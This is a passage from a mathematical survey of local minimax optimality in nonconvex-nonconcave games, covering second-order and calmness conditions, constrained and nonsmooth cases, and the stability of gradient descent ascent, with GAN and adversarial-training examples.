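At x = 0 the payoff is −(y₁ + y₂)², so the max-player is indifferent among all replies with y₁ + y₂ = 0. If each coordinate of y ranges over [−ε, ε], the slope of the envelope along t is ε³|t₂|, so only directions with t₂ = 0 are critical. Along t = (1,0) the sum is 0 + 2 = 2, so the origin passes the second-order test. It is a local minimax point because the max-player can answer x by choosing y₂ = ±ε/2, with the sign of x₂, and y₁ = x₁ − y₂. The payoff is then x₁² + (ε/2)³|x₂| − x₂², which is nonnegative when |x₂| ≤ (ε/2)³.

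Along t = (1,3), however, the matrix A − C B† Cᵀ has curvature −18 + 2 = −16, even though Cᵀt lies in the range of B. The game is therefore another counterexample to the condition in the first draft by Jin and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues state that their own sum is also −16 in this direction, but that is a slip. The extra term is half the limsup of

(2(z₁ + z₂) + 3z₂³)²/(z₁ + z₂)²,

taken where the expression being squared in the numerator is positive. They put this limsup at 4, which is right only for replies where z₂³ is negligible compared with z₁ + z₂. For z₂ = δ and z₁ = −δ + δ⁴, the ratio is about 9/δ², so the limsup is infinite. The slip does no harm to the conclusion, because (1,3) is not a critical direction and needs no second-order test.

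### Two sufficient conditions

A point can pass a necessary condition without being local minimax. For example, the origin of −x⁴ − y² passes with a sum of zero, but the min-player gains by moving. Zhang and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for a point to be local minimax, one using higher derivatives and the other using only second derivatives.

The higher-order condition (their Theorem 3.22) is a simplified version of Kawasaki's condition of 1992. It assumes that x is unconstrained and Y is convex, that (x*,y*) is stationary, and that y* maximises f(x*,·) over some ball. It then requires two things:

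- The sum in the necessary condition is strictly positive in every nonzero critical direction.
- Along any line leading away from a maximiser that shares the critical slope, u and v behave like powers, as in Kawasaki's condition.

Kawasaki's original condition also required weights that balance the x-gradients at several maximisers. At a stationary point, the x-gradient at y* is already zero, so putting all the weight on y* is enough.

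The power requirement, read literally, excludes some very simple games as well as payoffs that are flat in y at x*. In xy₁ − y₁² − y₂², for example, moving y₂ never changes the x-gradient, so v is zero along the y₂ direction. The ordinary Schur complement test still works for this game, since B is negative definite and the Schur complement is 1/2.

The joint-curvature condition (Theorem 3.23) combines Dem'yanov's treatment of nearly critical directions with Seeger's bound, in which the reply moves along with x. It assumes that f has continuous second derivatives, that (x*,y*) is a stationary point in the interior, and that y* is a local maximiser of f(x*,·). For every small ε, there must be a threshold r above zero and a bound R with the following property. Whenever the slope of φ_ε along a unit direction t is between 0 and r, the max-player has an active reply y that attains this slope,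 and a velocity w of length at most R, such that

tᵀAt + 2tᵀCw + wᵀBw > 0,

with A, B and C here taken at (x*,y) rather than at (x*,y*). The velocity must not lead out of the ball.

If the min-player controls a single number, there are only two unit directions, and r can be small enough to leave only the critical ones. With two or more numbers, nonzero slopes can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the threshold can admit noncritical directions however small r is. In the earlier example of the circle, (2x₁ + x₁² + x₂²)y + x₁³, the curvature is positive in both critical directions. But if t₁ is slightly negative, the reply that attains the slope is y = −ε, where A contributes −2ε and no permitted velocity w offsets this. The origin therefore fails the condition, which is the correct result because it is not a local minimax point.

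Zhang and colleagues separate the two conditions with a pair of one-dimensional games. In

f(x,y) = xy² + x²,

the payoff at x = 0 is zero for every y, so the power requirement fails and the higher-order condition does not apply. The Schur complement test does not apply either, because B = 0 at the origin. The envelope has slope ε² to the right and 0 to the left, which makes t = −1 the only critical direction. The only active reply that attains a slope of zero in this direction is y = 0, where the curvature is A = 2. The joint-curvature condition therefore confirms that the origin is local minimax.

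This particular game does not really need the theorem, since f(x,0) = x² and f(0,y) = 0 show at once that the origin is a saddle point. A second variable for the max-player gives a case where the theorem is more useful:

f(x,y) = −x² + 3xy₁ − y₁² + xy₂².

The origin is not a saddle point, because the payoff is −x² when y = 0. At x = 0, y₂ is a flat direction. The critical direction is again t = −1. In that direction the max-player can respond by moving y₁, which gives a curvature of −2 + 9/2 = 2.5, so the origin satisfies the joint-curvature condition.

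The reverse is true for xy³ − y⁶. At the origin, the active set contains only y = 0 and all second derivatives are zero, so the joint curvature is zero whatever velocity the max-player chooses. The higher-order condition succeeds because the sum is 1/2 in both directions.

Even together, the two conditions leave gaps. One can add the two games from the paper, with separate variables for each:

f(x,y) = x₁y₁³ − y₁⁶ + x₂y₂² + x₂².

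The origin is a local minimax point of the sum because it is a local minimax point of each part and the parts do not interact. But neither condition applies, because the flat direction y₂ violates the power requirement and the joint curvature along t = (1,0) is zero.

Both conditions also imply that x* is an isolated minimum of the local envelope, which is more than local minimaxity requires. They therefore cannot confirm that a point is local minimax if its envelope is flat, as it is at the minimax points of sin(x + y). For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues could not use them to classify quadratic games and needed a separate proof.

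### The exact answer for quadratic games

In a quadratic game without constraints, the payoff is

f(x,y) = ½xᵀAx + xᵀCy + ½yᵀBy,

possibly with linear terms added. For these games the conditions are both necessary and sufficient. Zhang and colleagues prove that a point is local minimax exactly when

- it is stationary,
- B is negative semidefinite, and
- xᵀ(A − C B† Cᵀ)x ≥ 0 for every x such that Cᵀx lies in the range of B.

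The last condition, from the first draft by Jin and colleagues, is written with a projection. The projection removes the moves x that let the max-player gain along a flat direction of its Hessian B. The Schur complement, with the pseudoinverse B† in place of B⁻¹, must then be positive semidefinite on the remaining subspace.

To see why the removed moves need no test, consider the global envelope first. For such a move x, the max-player can raise the payoff without limit, so φ(x) is infinite. On the remaining subspace, the best reply is −B†Cᵀx and

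φ(x) = ½xᵀ(A − C B† Cᵀ)x.

Near the origin, a max-player confined to a ball of radius ε can still use the flat directions. Let g be the part of Cᵀx that B sends to zero. If the max-player adds a step of length ε/2 along g to the reply −B†Cᵀx, the payoff is

½xᵀ(A − C B† Cᵀ)x + (ε/2)‖g‖.

The last term is proportional to the distance from the subspace. The negative terms it must offset are products of this distance and the length of x, so it outweighs them once x is small enough compared with ε. The local envelope is therefore nonnegative near the origin whenever the quadratic term is nonnegative on the subspace. The same argument works at any other stationary point.

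In the game −x² + xy, the maximiser can increase the payoff by moving y whenever x is nonzero, so the projection removes every nonzero x and the condition holds trivially even though A is negative. The origin is the only stationary point, so it is also the only local minimax point. The global minimax points are all the pairs (0,y), because φ is infinite whenever x is nonzero.

A game from Chae and colleagues contains both kinds of flat direction. After rearrangement, its payoff is

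f(x,y) = ½x₁² + x₂y₂ − ½(y₁ − y₃)².

B sends two directions to zero: moving y₂ alone, and moving y₁ and y₃ by the same amount. When x₂ changes, the maximiser can gain by moving y₂, so the projection removes x₂. Moving y₁ and y₃ together never changes the payoff, so it removes nothing. The remaining curvature is 1, in x₁, so every stationary point is local minimax. The stationary points form the line where x₁ = x₂ = y₂ = 0 and y₁ = y₃.

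Chae and colleagues call the projected matrix the restricted Schur complement. They prove that it must also be positive semidefinite in a general game if the max-player, in responding, never needs to move more than a fixed multiple of the min-player's move. The points studied in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) satisfy this condition.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a quadratic game has a global minimax point exactly when it has a local one, and that its local minimax points are exactly its stationary global minimax points. Linear terms add only the requirement that a stationary point exists, which rules out a payoff such as f = x. The local and global minimax points coincide for −x² + 5xy − y², where B is invertible, but differ for xy. In general, they differ whenever solutions exist and the maximiser can gain by moving along some flat direction of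 B when x changes. Shifting y along that direction from a local minimax point then gives a point that is still global minimax but no longer stationary.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to a hidden convexity. If a quadratic payoff has a minimax point, it is concave in y for every fixed x and its global envelope is convex, even if the payoff itself is not convex in x. For example, the envelope of −x² + xy is 0 at x = 0 and infinite elsewhere, which counts as convex.

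### Why quadratic games mislead

Researchers often study a general game near a stationary point through its second-order Taylor expansion, which is a quadratic game. If B is invertible and the Schur complement has no zero eigenvalue, the point is local minimax in the full game exactly when it is local minimax in the expansion. Otherwise, it can be local minimax in either game but not the other. For example, the origin is a local minimax point of −x² + 4xy³ − y⁶, but the expansion there is −x², which has no local minimax points.

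The opposite error occurs for x³y at (0,1). Every second derivative is zero there, so the second-order expansion is the zero function, for which every point is local minimax. But as shown earlier, (0,1) is not a local minimax point of the full game. The necessary condition for general B does not rule out the point either, since both directions are critical and the sum is zero.

Zhang and colleagues obtained this example, x³y, by replacing x with x³ in the game xy. Relabelling the min-player's choices in this way preserves local and global minimax points but not stationarity. In xy, the point (0,1) is global minimax but not stationary, so it cannot be local minimax. In x³y, the gradient at (0,1) is zero, but the point is still global minimax and not local minimax. A quadratic game cannot have a stationary global minimax point that is not local minimax.

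The link between the existence of global and local solutions breaks down as well. In the game

f(x,y) = −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy,

the max-player can get 1/4 when x = 0, by playing y = 1 or y = −1, and more than that for any other x. The global minimax points are therefore (0,1) and (0,−1), which the paper prints with the coordinates swapped. Neither is stationary, because the x-gradient is −y. The only stationary point is (0,0), where B = 1, so y = 0 is a local minimum for the max-player. The game has global minimax points but no local ones.

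The payoff x³ − x − y² has a local minimax point but no global one. At (1/√3, 0), A is about 3.46, B is −2 and C is 0, so the point passes even the strict test for a local saddle point. The max-player's best choice is always y = 0, so the envelope is x³ − x. This falls without limit as x decreases, and any x below −2/√3 (about −1.15) is better for the min-player than the local solution.

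## Calm local minimax points, constraints and nonsmooth games, 2020 to 2025

Second derivatives alone cannot determine whether a point is local minimax, as the payoffs −x² and −x² + xy³ showed. This is because the definition by Jin and colleagues lets the max-player's response radius shrink to zero at any rate.

Suppose the min-player moves by s from a stationary point and the max-player replies by moving r. The payoff changes by

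½(sᵀAs + 2sᵀCr + rᵀBr)

plus an error that is small compared with ‖s‖² + ‖r‖². If ‖r‖ is at most a constant times ‖s‖, the error is also small compared with ‖s‖², so it cannot outweigh a second-order term of that size. A faster reply removes this guarantee. In −x² + xy³, the reply y = x^(1/3) makes xy³ equal to x², so a fourth-order term cancels the curvature.

### A response in proportion to the move

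In 2023, Xiaoxiao Ma, Wei Yao, Jane Ye and Jin Zhang proposed a narrower notion in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*. They call a point calm local minimax if it satisfies the definition of Jin and colleagues with the response radius h(δ) = Mδ, for some constant M. If the min-player moves by up to δ, the max-player doesn't need to move by more than Mδ. The name comes from variational analysis, where a function is calm at a point if its change is at most a constant times the distance from that point.

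The game −x² + 2xy, an example from *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, has a calm local minimax point at the origin. After the min-player moves to x, the max-player can restore the payoff to 0 by playing y = x/2, so M = 1/2 is enough. In −x² + xy³, the max-player must move at least |x|^(1/3) to restore the payoff to 0, which exceeds any fixed multiple of |x| once x is small enough. The origin of that game is therefore local minimax but not calm.

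Calmness can exclude points that seem to be good solutions. Ma and colleagues give the example −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶ = −(x − y³)². The max-player can always reach a payoff of 0 by choosing the cube root of x, so the origin is both a global and a local minimax point. It is not calm, because the cube root is again too large relative to x. If the max-player chose s = y³ directly, the payoff would be −(x − s)² and the origin would be calm with M = 1. Relabelling the max-player's choices in this way preserves local minimax points but can change whether they are calm, so calmness depends partly on how a game is written. This is a drawback when the choices are network weights, because weights are only one of many ways to describe the same network.

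### Which local minimax points are calm

Every local saddle point is calm, since the max-player can stay where it is. Strict local minimax points are also calm. When B is negative definite, the best reply to a small move s is approximately −B⁻¹Cᵀs, so any M above ‖B⁻¹Cᵀ‖ is large enough.

Ma and colleagues show that every local minimax point with B negative definite is calm, even if the Schur complement has a zero eigenvalue. If the best replies moved ever faster relative to x, the change in x would be negligible compared with the change r in the reply, and the payoff would change by about ½rᵀBr, which is negative. Then either the max-player would have done better to stay at y*, or the point is not local minimax, and both contradict the assumptions. In the game sin(x + y), for example, the Schur complement is zero at every local minimax point, but each of these points is calm with M = 1.

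Calm points can also have a singular B, as the origin does in the game −x² + 2xy. In the game −x⁴ + 4x²y² − y⁴, all second derivatives vanish at the origin. A best reply to x is y = √2|x|, which gives a payoff of 3x⁴, so the origin is calm. It is not a local saddle point, because moving x away from 0 lowers the payoff to −x⁴ if y stays at 0.

A global minimax point is calm if some best reply to each nearby x lies within a constant times ‖x − x*‖ of y*. For an unconstrained max-player, this holds when two conditions are met:

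- the gradient of f in y changes by at most a constant times the change in x,
- the length of that gradient is at least a constant times the distance from y to the nearest best reply.

Strong concavity in y implies the second condition, but the condition also allows the best replies to form a curve, as can happen when a network has redundant weights.

### Conditions on the second derivatives

For a twice continuously differentiable payoff without constraints, Ma and colleagues prove that a calm local minimax point is stationary, that B is negative semidefinite there, and that for every direction t of the min-player there is a direction w of the max-player with

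tᵀAt + 2tᵀCw + wᵀBw ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the joint curvature that Seeger used in 1988. In the proof, the min-player moves by αt, where t has length 1, and calmness ensures that the max-player's reply is at most Mα long. The reply divided by α therefore stays bounded and converges to some w along a sequence of α falling to zero. The payoff after both moves is at least f(x*,y*), so dividing its change by α²/2 and taking the limit gives the inequality. Without calmness, the replies divided by α could grow without bound, and then no w would exist.

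For −x² + 2xy and t = 1, the expression is −2 + 4w, which is nonnegative when w ≥ 1/2. For −(x − y³)², it is −2 for every w, which confirms that the origin is not calm.

The matching sufficient condition requires a stationary point where B is negative definite and every nonzero t has a w that makes the expression positive. Because B is negative definite, the expression is largest at w = −B⁻¹Cᵀt, so this is the Schur complement test again, though it now also shows that the point is calm. The improvement is therefore only in the necessary condition.

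Chae and colleagues had shown a month earlier that the restricted Schur complement must be positive semidefinite at such points. The two conditions are equivalent. For a fixed t, the joint curvature is a quadratic function of w. If Cᵀt lies outside the range of B, the max-player can make this curvature as large as desired, so t automatically satisfies the joint-curvature condition. Otherwise, the largest joint curvature is tᵀ(A − C B† Cᵀ)t, which is the quantity that the restricted condition requires to be nonnegative.

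Every local minimax point is calm in quadratic games, where Zhang and colleagues proved the condition exact. The max-player's extra step along the flat directions is proportional to ε, and their argument holds for all moves of the min-player up to a fixed multiple of ε. Choosing ε in proportion to the min-player's move therefore makes the max-player's whole reply proportional to that move.

### Passing the test without being a solution

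Outside quadratic games, the condition is necessary for calm points but not sufficient. Consider

f(x,y) = xy + y⁴.

The origin is stationary, with A = B = 0 and C = 1. The range of B contains only 0, so the only direction to test is t = 0, and the condition holds trivially. But y = 0 is a local minimum of f(0,y) = y⁴, so the origin is not local minimax. The game xy − y⁴ has the same second derivatives at the origin, which is a local saddle point of that game. When B is singular, second derivatives may not determine whether y* is a local maximum.

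A stationary point (x*,y*) is nondegenerate if the full Hessian in (x,y) is invertible there. Haichen Hu and David Simchi-Levi prove in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* that if y* is a local maximiser of f(x*,·) at such a point, the point is calm local minimax exactly when the restricted Schur complement is positive definite. The invertible Hessian rules out a zero eigenvalue in the restricted Schur complement, which closes the usual gap between necessary and sufficient conditions.

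Their proof builds the reply explicitly. Rotate the max-player's coordinates so that B has an invertible block −D and is zero elsewhere, and split C into the matching parts C₁ and C₂. To a move s, the max-player replies with D⁻¹C₁ᵀs in the curved directions and (λ/2)C₂ᵀs in the flat ones. The payoff then rises by approximately

½sᵀ(A + C₁D⁻¹C₁ᵀ + λC₂C₂ᵀ)s.

The restricted condition makes the first two terms positive wherever C₂ᵀs = 0, and a large enough λ makes the sum positive everywhere else. Since the reply is linear in s, the point is calm.

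The invertibility assumption, however, forces C₂ to have full column rank, so for every flat direction of B, some change in x must make the payoff rise or fall along that direction. Redundant weights violate this condition because they create directions along which the payoff never changes. In the earlier game in which the max-player sets m = w₁w₂ − 1, the full Hessian is singular and the exact test does not apply. The result thus covers flat directions like the one in xy, but not the redundancy that made singular B a concern for neural networks.

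### Other limits on the reply

In *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?*, Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) suggest an alternative to the proportional limit. They say nobody has carefully discussed how freely the response radius may be chosen, and they propose letting the max-player reply only along directions in the range of B. They call the result a local restricted minimax point. The necessary condition is then that A − C B† Cᵀ is positive semidefinite in every direction, with no assumption about the rate of the reply.

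Their motivating example is −(a/2)x² + cxy, with a positive and c nonzero. For a = c = 2, this is −x² + 2xy, and the origin is calm local minimax. If the max-player must choose y between −1 and 1, the min-player can make the payoff negative by choosing |x| > 2, so the origin is not a global solution. They find it odd that a quadratic game can have a local solution but no global one. Under their definition, the origin is not a local solution, because the max-player has no reply when B = 0.

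The objection depends on the bound on y, because the origin is a global minimax point if y may be any number. The restricted definition proposed as a remedy is also unstable. Subtracting μy² from the payoff gives B = −2μ and a Schur complement of −2 + 2/μ, so for any μ between 0 and 1 the origin is a strict local minimax point and satisfies both definitions. At μ = 0 it fails the restricted definition, even though lowering μ only reduces the penalty on the max-player's replies.

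In 2020, Oren Mangoubi and Nisheeth Vishnoi had limited the reply in another way. In their greedy adversarial equilibrium, the max-player starts at y* and may follow only paths along which the payoff keeps rising at some minimum rate. The point y* must be an approximate local maximum, and x* must be an approximate local minimum of the highest payoff such a path can reach. The max-player may therefore travel far, but cannot pass through a region of lower payoff to reach a higher one. For example, in 0.2xy − cos y, no such path leads from −π to π. Mangoubi and Vishnoi prove that these equilibria exist for every bounded payoff with sufficiently smooth derivatives, whereas some games have no local minimax point. The proof relies on the tolerance in the definition, so it does not guarantee exact local minimax points.

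### Perturbations on the boundary

The tests so far assume that both players can move in every direction, but in adversarial training the worst perturbation often lies on the boundary of the allowed set. For example, if the loss is linear in the perturbation and each pixel may change by at most a fixed amount, the attacker maximizes the loss by changing every relevant pixel by the full amount. The gradient in y is then nonzero at the best reply.

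The tangent cone replaces the set of all directions. It contains every w that is a limit of (y_k − y*)/α_k, where the points y_k belong to Y and approach y* while the positive numbers α_k fall to zero. In the interior it contains all directions, while at the left end of the interval from 0 to 1 it contains only w ≥ 0. For a smooth payoff, Ma and colleagues show that at a calm local minimax point

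- ∇ₓfᵀt ≥ 0 for every t in the min-player's tangent cone,
- ∇ᵧfᵀw ≤ 0 for every w in the max-player's.

A small game from the same paper shows how a boundary changes the second-order test. A classifier should have a low loss on each of two categories, so the min-player minimises the larger of ℓ₁(x) = x − x³ and ℓ₂(x) = −x³. The max-player puts weight y on the first category and 1 − y on the second, which gives

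f(x,y) = xy − x³, with y between 0 and 1.

With y fixed at 0, the payoff is −x³, so the min-player gains by increasing x from 0 and the origin is not a local saddle point. If the max-player can reply with y = δ, the payoff for x between 0 and δ is at least δx − x³, which is nonnegative when δ is at most 1. For negative x, the payoff is positive at y = 0. The origin is therefore a calm local minimax point with M = 1.

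The second-order expression is 2tw. For t = 1, the max-player can make it positive. For t = −1, the max-player can achieve at most 0, because w cannot be negative, so the test is inconclusive. It should be, because the payoff xy + x³ has the same second derivatives at the origin, yet the origin is not a solution of that game. If the min-player moves to x < 0 there, the max-player's best response is y = 0, and the payoff is x³, which is negative.

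### Multipliers and curved constraints

When the gradient in y is nonzero, the shape of the boundary matters as well. A max-player who slides along a curved boundary cannot move in a straight line, and the bend changes the payoff to second order. Multipliers account for this change. Suppose that the constraints are pᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for the min-player and qᵢ(y) ≤ 0 for the max-player. The Lagrangian is

L = f + Σ αᵢpᵢ(x) − Σ βᵢqᵢ(y),

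with nonnegative multipliers that are zero for inactive constraints and that make both gradients of L vanish. In the second-order test, the Hessian of L replaces the Hessian of f. Each player's directions must be critical, meaning that they lie in the tangent cone and leave that player's first-order payoff unchanged. If several sets of multipliers β qualify, the inequality must hold for all of them.

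Take a max-player who chooses a point in the unit disc, and the payoff

f(x,y) = −x²/4 + y₁ + xy₂.

At x = 0 the best reply is (1,0), where the gradient in y is (1,0). Writing the constraint as (y₁² + y₂² − 1)/2 ≤ 0 gives β = 1. The payoff is linear in y, so B = 0, but the yy block of the Hessian of L is minus the identity. The critical directions are those with w₁ = 0, and the test expression is

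−t²/2 + 2tw₂ − w₂².

Its largest value is t²/2, at w₂ = t, so the point is calm local minimax. Direct calculation gives the same result. The best reply to x is (1,x)/√(1 + x²), so the envelope is √(1 + x²) − x²/4, whose second derivative at 0 is 1/2. The curvature that limits the max-player comes entirely from the disc constraint.

A limit on each coordinate works differently, because the sides of a square or a cube are flat. If the loss has a nonzero slope in every pixel at the worst perturbation, that perturbation is at a corner and remains the best local reply after any small enough change in the weights. The local envelope is then f(x,y*). At such a corner, a local minimax point is the same as a local saddle point, and the Schur complement is not needed. The neighbourhood where this holds may be tiny, since it ends as soon as the slope in one pixel changes sign.

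Yu-Hong Dai and Liwei Zhang gave the first conditions of this type for local minimax points in 2020. They assumed the Jacobian uniqueness condition, which makes the best reply unique and smooth near the point. Ma and colleagues replace it with the much weaker assumption that, near the point, the distance to the allowed set is at most a constant times the constraint violation. Linear constraints always satisfy this assumption.

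They also sharpen the necessary condition by restricting w to critical directions. Dai and Zhang's test, as they restate it, uses the Schur complement of L, which lets w range over all directions, including those that leave the allowed set. The payoff −x²/4 + y₁ + x(y₁ − 1), with y in the unit disc, shows the difference. At x = 0 and y = (1,0), the Schur complement of L is −1/2 + 1 = 1/2, so the point passes that test. But the 1 comes from changing y₁, which is not a critical direction. The sharper condition requires w₁ = 0, so the expression is at most −t²/2 and the point fails. This is the correct result because (1,0) remains the best reply as long as x is above −1, so the min-player is minimizing 1 − x²/4, which is largest at x = 0.

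### Payoffs with kinks

Many neural networks use rectified linear units, which output the larger of 0 and their input, so their payoffs have kinks. In 2022, Jiang and Chen used directional derivatives to derive conditions for local minimax points of nonsmooth payoffs, and applied these conditions to GANs. They assumed that X and Y are convex. Ma and colleagues did not need convexity, but their conditions concern calm local minimax points.

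The first-order condition for smooth payoffs can fail at a calm local minimax point when the payoff has a kink. For example, −|x − y| has such a point at the origin, because the max-player can answer x with y = x and restore the payoff to 0. But with y fixed at 0, the payoff is −|x|, which has slope −1 in both directions. Ma and colleagues therefore use a joint condition in the general case. For every permitted direction t in x, there must be a permitted direction w in y such that the slope of f along (t,w), defined as an upper limit, is nonnegative. In this example, w = t satisfies the condition. The simpler condition, with a separate slope for each player, is valid when the joint slope is the sum of the separate ones, which is not the case for −|x − y|.

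The second-order test also becomes directional. Suppose a generator with one weight x outputs x₊, the larger of 0 and x, and all the real data are 0. With the penalised discriminator used earlier, the payoff is x₊y − (ρ/2)y². For t = 1, the test expression 2w − ρw² has a maximum of 1/ρ. For t = −1, the first term disappears and the maximum is 0. The curvature is one-sided because the generator's output stays at 0 when x is negative, so it matches the real data and the discriminator has no difference to detect.

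For smooth payoffs without constraints, one can compare the two approaches directly. As Ma and colleagues restate it, Jiang and Chen's second-order condition requires tᵀAt ≥ 0, but essentially only in directions t where the slope in x is zero at every reply near y*. In the game

f(x,y) = −y² + xy + x³ + x⁴,

the best reply is x/2 and the envelope is x²/4 + x³ + x⁴. Its stationary points are x = 0, −1/4 and −1/2, with second derivatives 1/2, −1/4 and 1/2, so the middle one is a local maximum of the envelope. The Schur complement test rejects it. Jiang and Chen's condition does not, because the slope in x changes with y and no nonzero direction remains to be tested.

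Their condition has the advantage of holding at every local minimax point, calm or not, so it correctly admits the origin for −x² + xy³, which the sharper calm test rejects. A point that fails the calm test may still be local minimax, unless something else, such as a negative definite B, guarantees that every local minimax point there is calm.

### When the min-player's choice limits the max-player

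In some problems, the max-player's allowed set Y(x) depends on x, for instance when a defender can spend money to reduce what an attacker can do. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems*, extend the conditions to this case, with the definition otherwise unchanged. They mention adversarial training and network flows under attack among the applications.

Suppose the defender pays x² and the attacker can do any damage y up to 3 − 2x. The payoff is x² + y, and the attacker always goes to the limit, so the envelope is x² − 2x + 3. The solution is x = 1 and y = 1, with a payoff of 2. At this point, the derivative of f in x is 2, so the min-player would like to reduce x if y stayed fixed. What prevents this is that a smaller x would allow more damage. The constraint y + 2x − 3 ≤ 0 now contains both variables, and the Lagrangian is

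L = x² + y − β(y + 2x − 3).

Its y-derivative is zero when β = 1, and its x-derivative, 2x − 2β, is then zero at x = 1. The multiplier β is the rate at which the attacker's best value rises as the attacker's limit is loosened, and the min-player balances this effect against the direct effect of x on the objective. When x changes by a small amount t, the attacker moves y by −2t, so the point is calm with M = 2. The second-order expression, 2t², is positive for t ≠ 0, which confirms the solution.

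Weak duality does not hold for such games. If the attacker moves first and chooses y = 5, the constraint forces x to be −1 or lower, and the payoff is at least 6. The attacker therefore does better by moving first, which cannot happen when the players' sets are independent. Ma and Ye note that finding a solution can be NP-hard even if f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y and the only shared constraint is linear.

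Ma and Ye prove that a calm local minimax point has multipliers that make the Lagrangian L stationary if the min-player's constraints satisfy the same distance bound as before and the max-player has a direction that leads strictly inside all active inequality constraints. Every critical direction t must then have a reply w and multipliers for which the Hessian of L is nonnegative along (t,w). This second-order condition becomes sufficient if the inequality is strict and the max-player's own problem satisfies a strong second-order condition. Under further assumptions, they also give a formula for w, whereas the earlier work established only that a suitable reply exists.

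## Which of these points gradient methods reach, 2018 to 2026

A solution concept is useful for training only if an algorithm can find the points it describes. Most of the theory concerns whether a gradient method returns to a stationary point after a small disturbance. For local minimax points, this depends largely on whether B is invertible.

### Gradient descent ascent near a stationary point

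In gradient descent ascent, both players take a gradient step at the same time:

x ← x − (η/γ)∇ₓf(x,y), y ← y + η∇ᵧf(x,y).

The max-player's step size is η, and the timescale ratio γ is how many times larger it is than the min-player's. As η shrinks, the steps trace out a smooth path called the flow. Near a stationary point, the flow depends on the Jacobian with rows

(−A/γ, −C/γ) and (Cᵀ, B).

This is the matrix that Berard and colleagues examined in trained GANs, with the signs reversed and the min-player's row divided by γ. A point is linearly stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The flow then converges to the point from any start close enough to it, and so do the method's discrete steps if η is small enough. Jin and colleagues cite a theorem that, under a bound on the step size, the set of starting points from which the method converges to an unstable point has zero volume.

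When each player controls one number, the eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when the Jacobian has negative trace and positive determinant. For −x² + 5xy − y², the Jacobian at the origin has rows (2/γ, −5/γ) and (5, −2), so its trace is 2/γ − 2 and its determinant is 21/γ. The origin is therefore stable exactly when γ exceeds 1. At γ = 1, the flow circles the origin and the actual steps spiral outwards. At γ = 2, the steps spiral inwards if η is below 2/21, or about 0.095.

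A strict local saddle point is stable at every ratio. To see this, take an eigenvalue λ whose eigenvector has the parts p in x and q in y. Multiplying the eigenvalue equation by the conjugates of γp and q and adding the results gives

Re λ · (γ‖p‖² + ‖q‖²) = −p̄ᵀAp + q̄ᵀBq.

The terms with C cancel because they contribute only to the imaginary part. The right-hand side is negative when A is positive definite and B is negative definite, so C can make the players circle such a point but cannot drive them away from it.

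The converse is false. Daskalakis and Panageas showed in 2018 that gradient descent ascent also has stable points that are not local saddle points, and Mazumdar and Ratliff found the same in games with more players. The origin of −x² + 5xy − y² is an example for any γ above 1. It is a local minimax point, so settling there is no failure. But the method can also settle at points that are no solution for a min-player who moves first. Consider

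f(x,y) = (3/2)x² + 2xy + ½y².

The trace is 1 − 3/γ and the determinant is 1/γ, so the origin is stable for every γ below 3. Since B = 1, the origin is a local minimum in the max-player's variable. It is a strict local maximin point, the solution when the max-player moves first.

Suppose the players play this game and −½x² + 5xy − y² at once, with separate variables for each. The origin of the second game is a local minimax point and is stable for γ above 1/2. The origin of the sum is stable for γ between 1/2 and 3, but it is neither local minimax nor local maximin, because the origin is not local minimax in the first game and not local maximin in the second. Jin and colleagues prove that for every fixed ratio, some game has a stable point that is neither.

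### Raising the timescale ratio

The two games above suggest increasing γ, which stabilises the local minimax point and destabilises the local maximin point. When each player controls one number and A and B are both negative, a strict local minimax point is stable exactly when γ exceeds A/B. Since A/B can be arbitrarily large, no single value of γ works for every game.

Jin and colleagues describe how the eigenvalues of the Jacobian separate into two groups as γ grows, provided B is invertible. One group approaches the eigenvalues of B, and the other approaches −1/γ times the eigenvalues of the Schur complement, which is the curvature in the min-player's variable once the max-player's reply is taken into account. For −x² + 5xy − y² at γ = 100, the eigenvalues are about −1.87 and −0.112, compared with the limiting values −2 and −10.5/100. A point is a strict local minimax point if B is negative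 definite and the Schur complement is positive definite, and under these conditions all the eigenvalues have negative real parts for large γ.

Their Theorem 28 states the result:

- Every strict local minimax point is stable once γ is large enough.
- Every point that is stable at arbitrarily large ratios is either a strict local minimax point or a stationary point where B is singular.

Intuitively, a much faster max-player gets close to the best local reply before the min-player has moved far, so the min-player in effect descends the local envelope. But the second group of eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to 1/γ, which slows the min-player's progress accordingly.

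Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove that a sufficiently regular stationary point is stable for all ratios above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Any other such point that is stable at some ratio becomes unstable above its own finite threshold. Jin and colleagues' definition of the limit already implies that these thresholds exist. Fiez and Ratliff add a way to compute them, convergence rates, and an extension to noisy gradients.

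The computation uses a guard map, a tool from control theory that detects when an eigenvalue reaches the boundary of the stable region as the ratio changes. One of their examples is, up to scaling, the game

f(x,y) = −½x₁² − x₁y₁ − ¼y₁² + ¼x₂² + ½x₂y₂ − ½y₂².

The second pair of variables has a strict saddle point at the origin, which is stable at every ratio. For the first pair, A = −1 and B = −1/2, so the threshold is 2. Computing the threshold requires the second derivatives at the solution, which nobody knows before training.

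Fiez and Ratliff prove a stronger result for GANs with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. Under common assumptions, including that the generator can reproduce the data, the equilibrium is a strict local minimax point and is stable at every positive ratio. The ratio can still affect the speed of convergence, as in the one-parameter GAN xy − (ρ/2)y². The Jacobian of its gradient flow has trace −ρ and determinant 1/γ, so the origin is always stable. Disturbances die out at the rate ρ/2 as long as γ is at most 4/ρ². Above that, the min-player is too slow and the rate falls to about 1/(ργ). A stronger penalty thus lowers the ratio at which convergence starts to slow.

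Fiez and Ratliff observed a similar trade-off when they trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Tuning the ratio, the penalty and the averaging of the weights over time together significantly improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. The experiments are good evidence that unequal step sizes help, but weaker evidence for the explanation based on local minimax points, because one cannot tell from an image score what kind of point training has reached, and the theorem predicts stability at every ratio.

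### What goes wrong when B is singular

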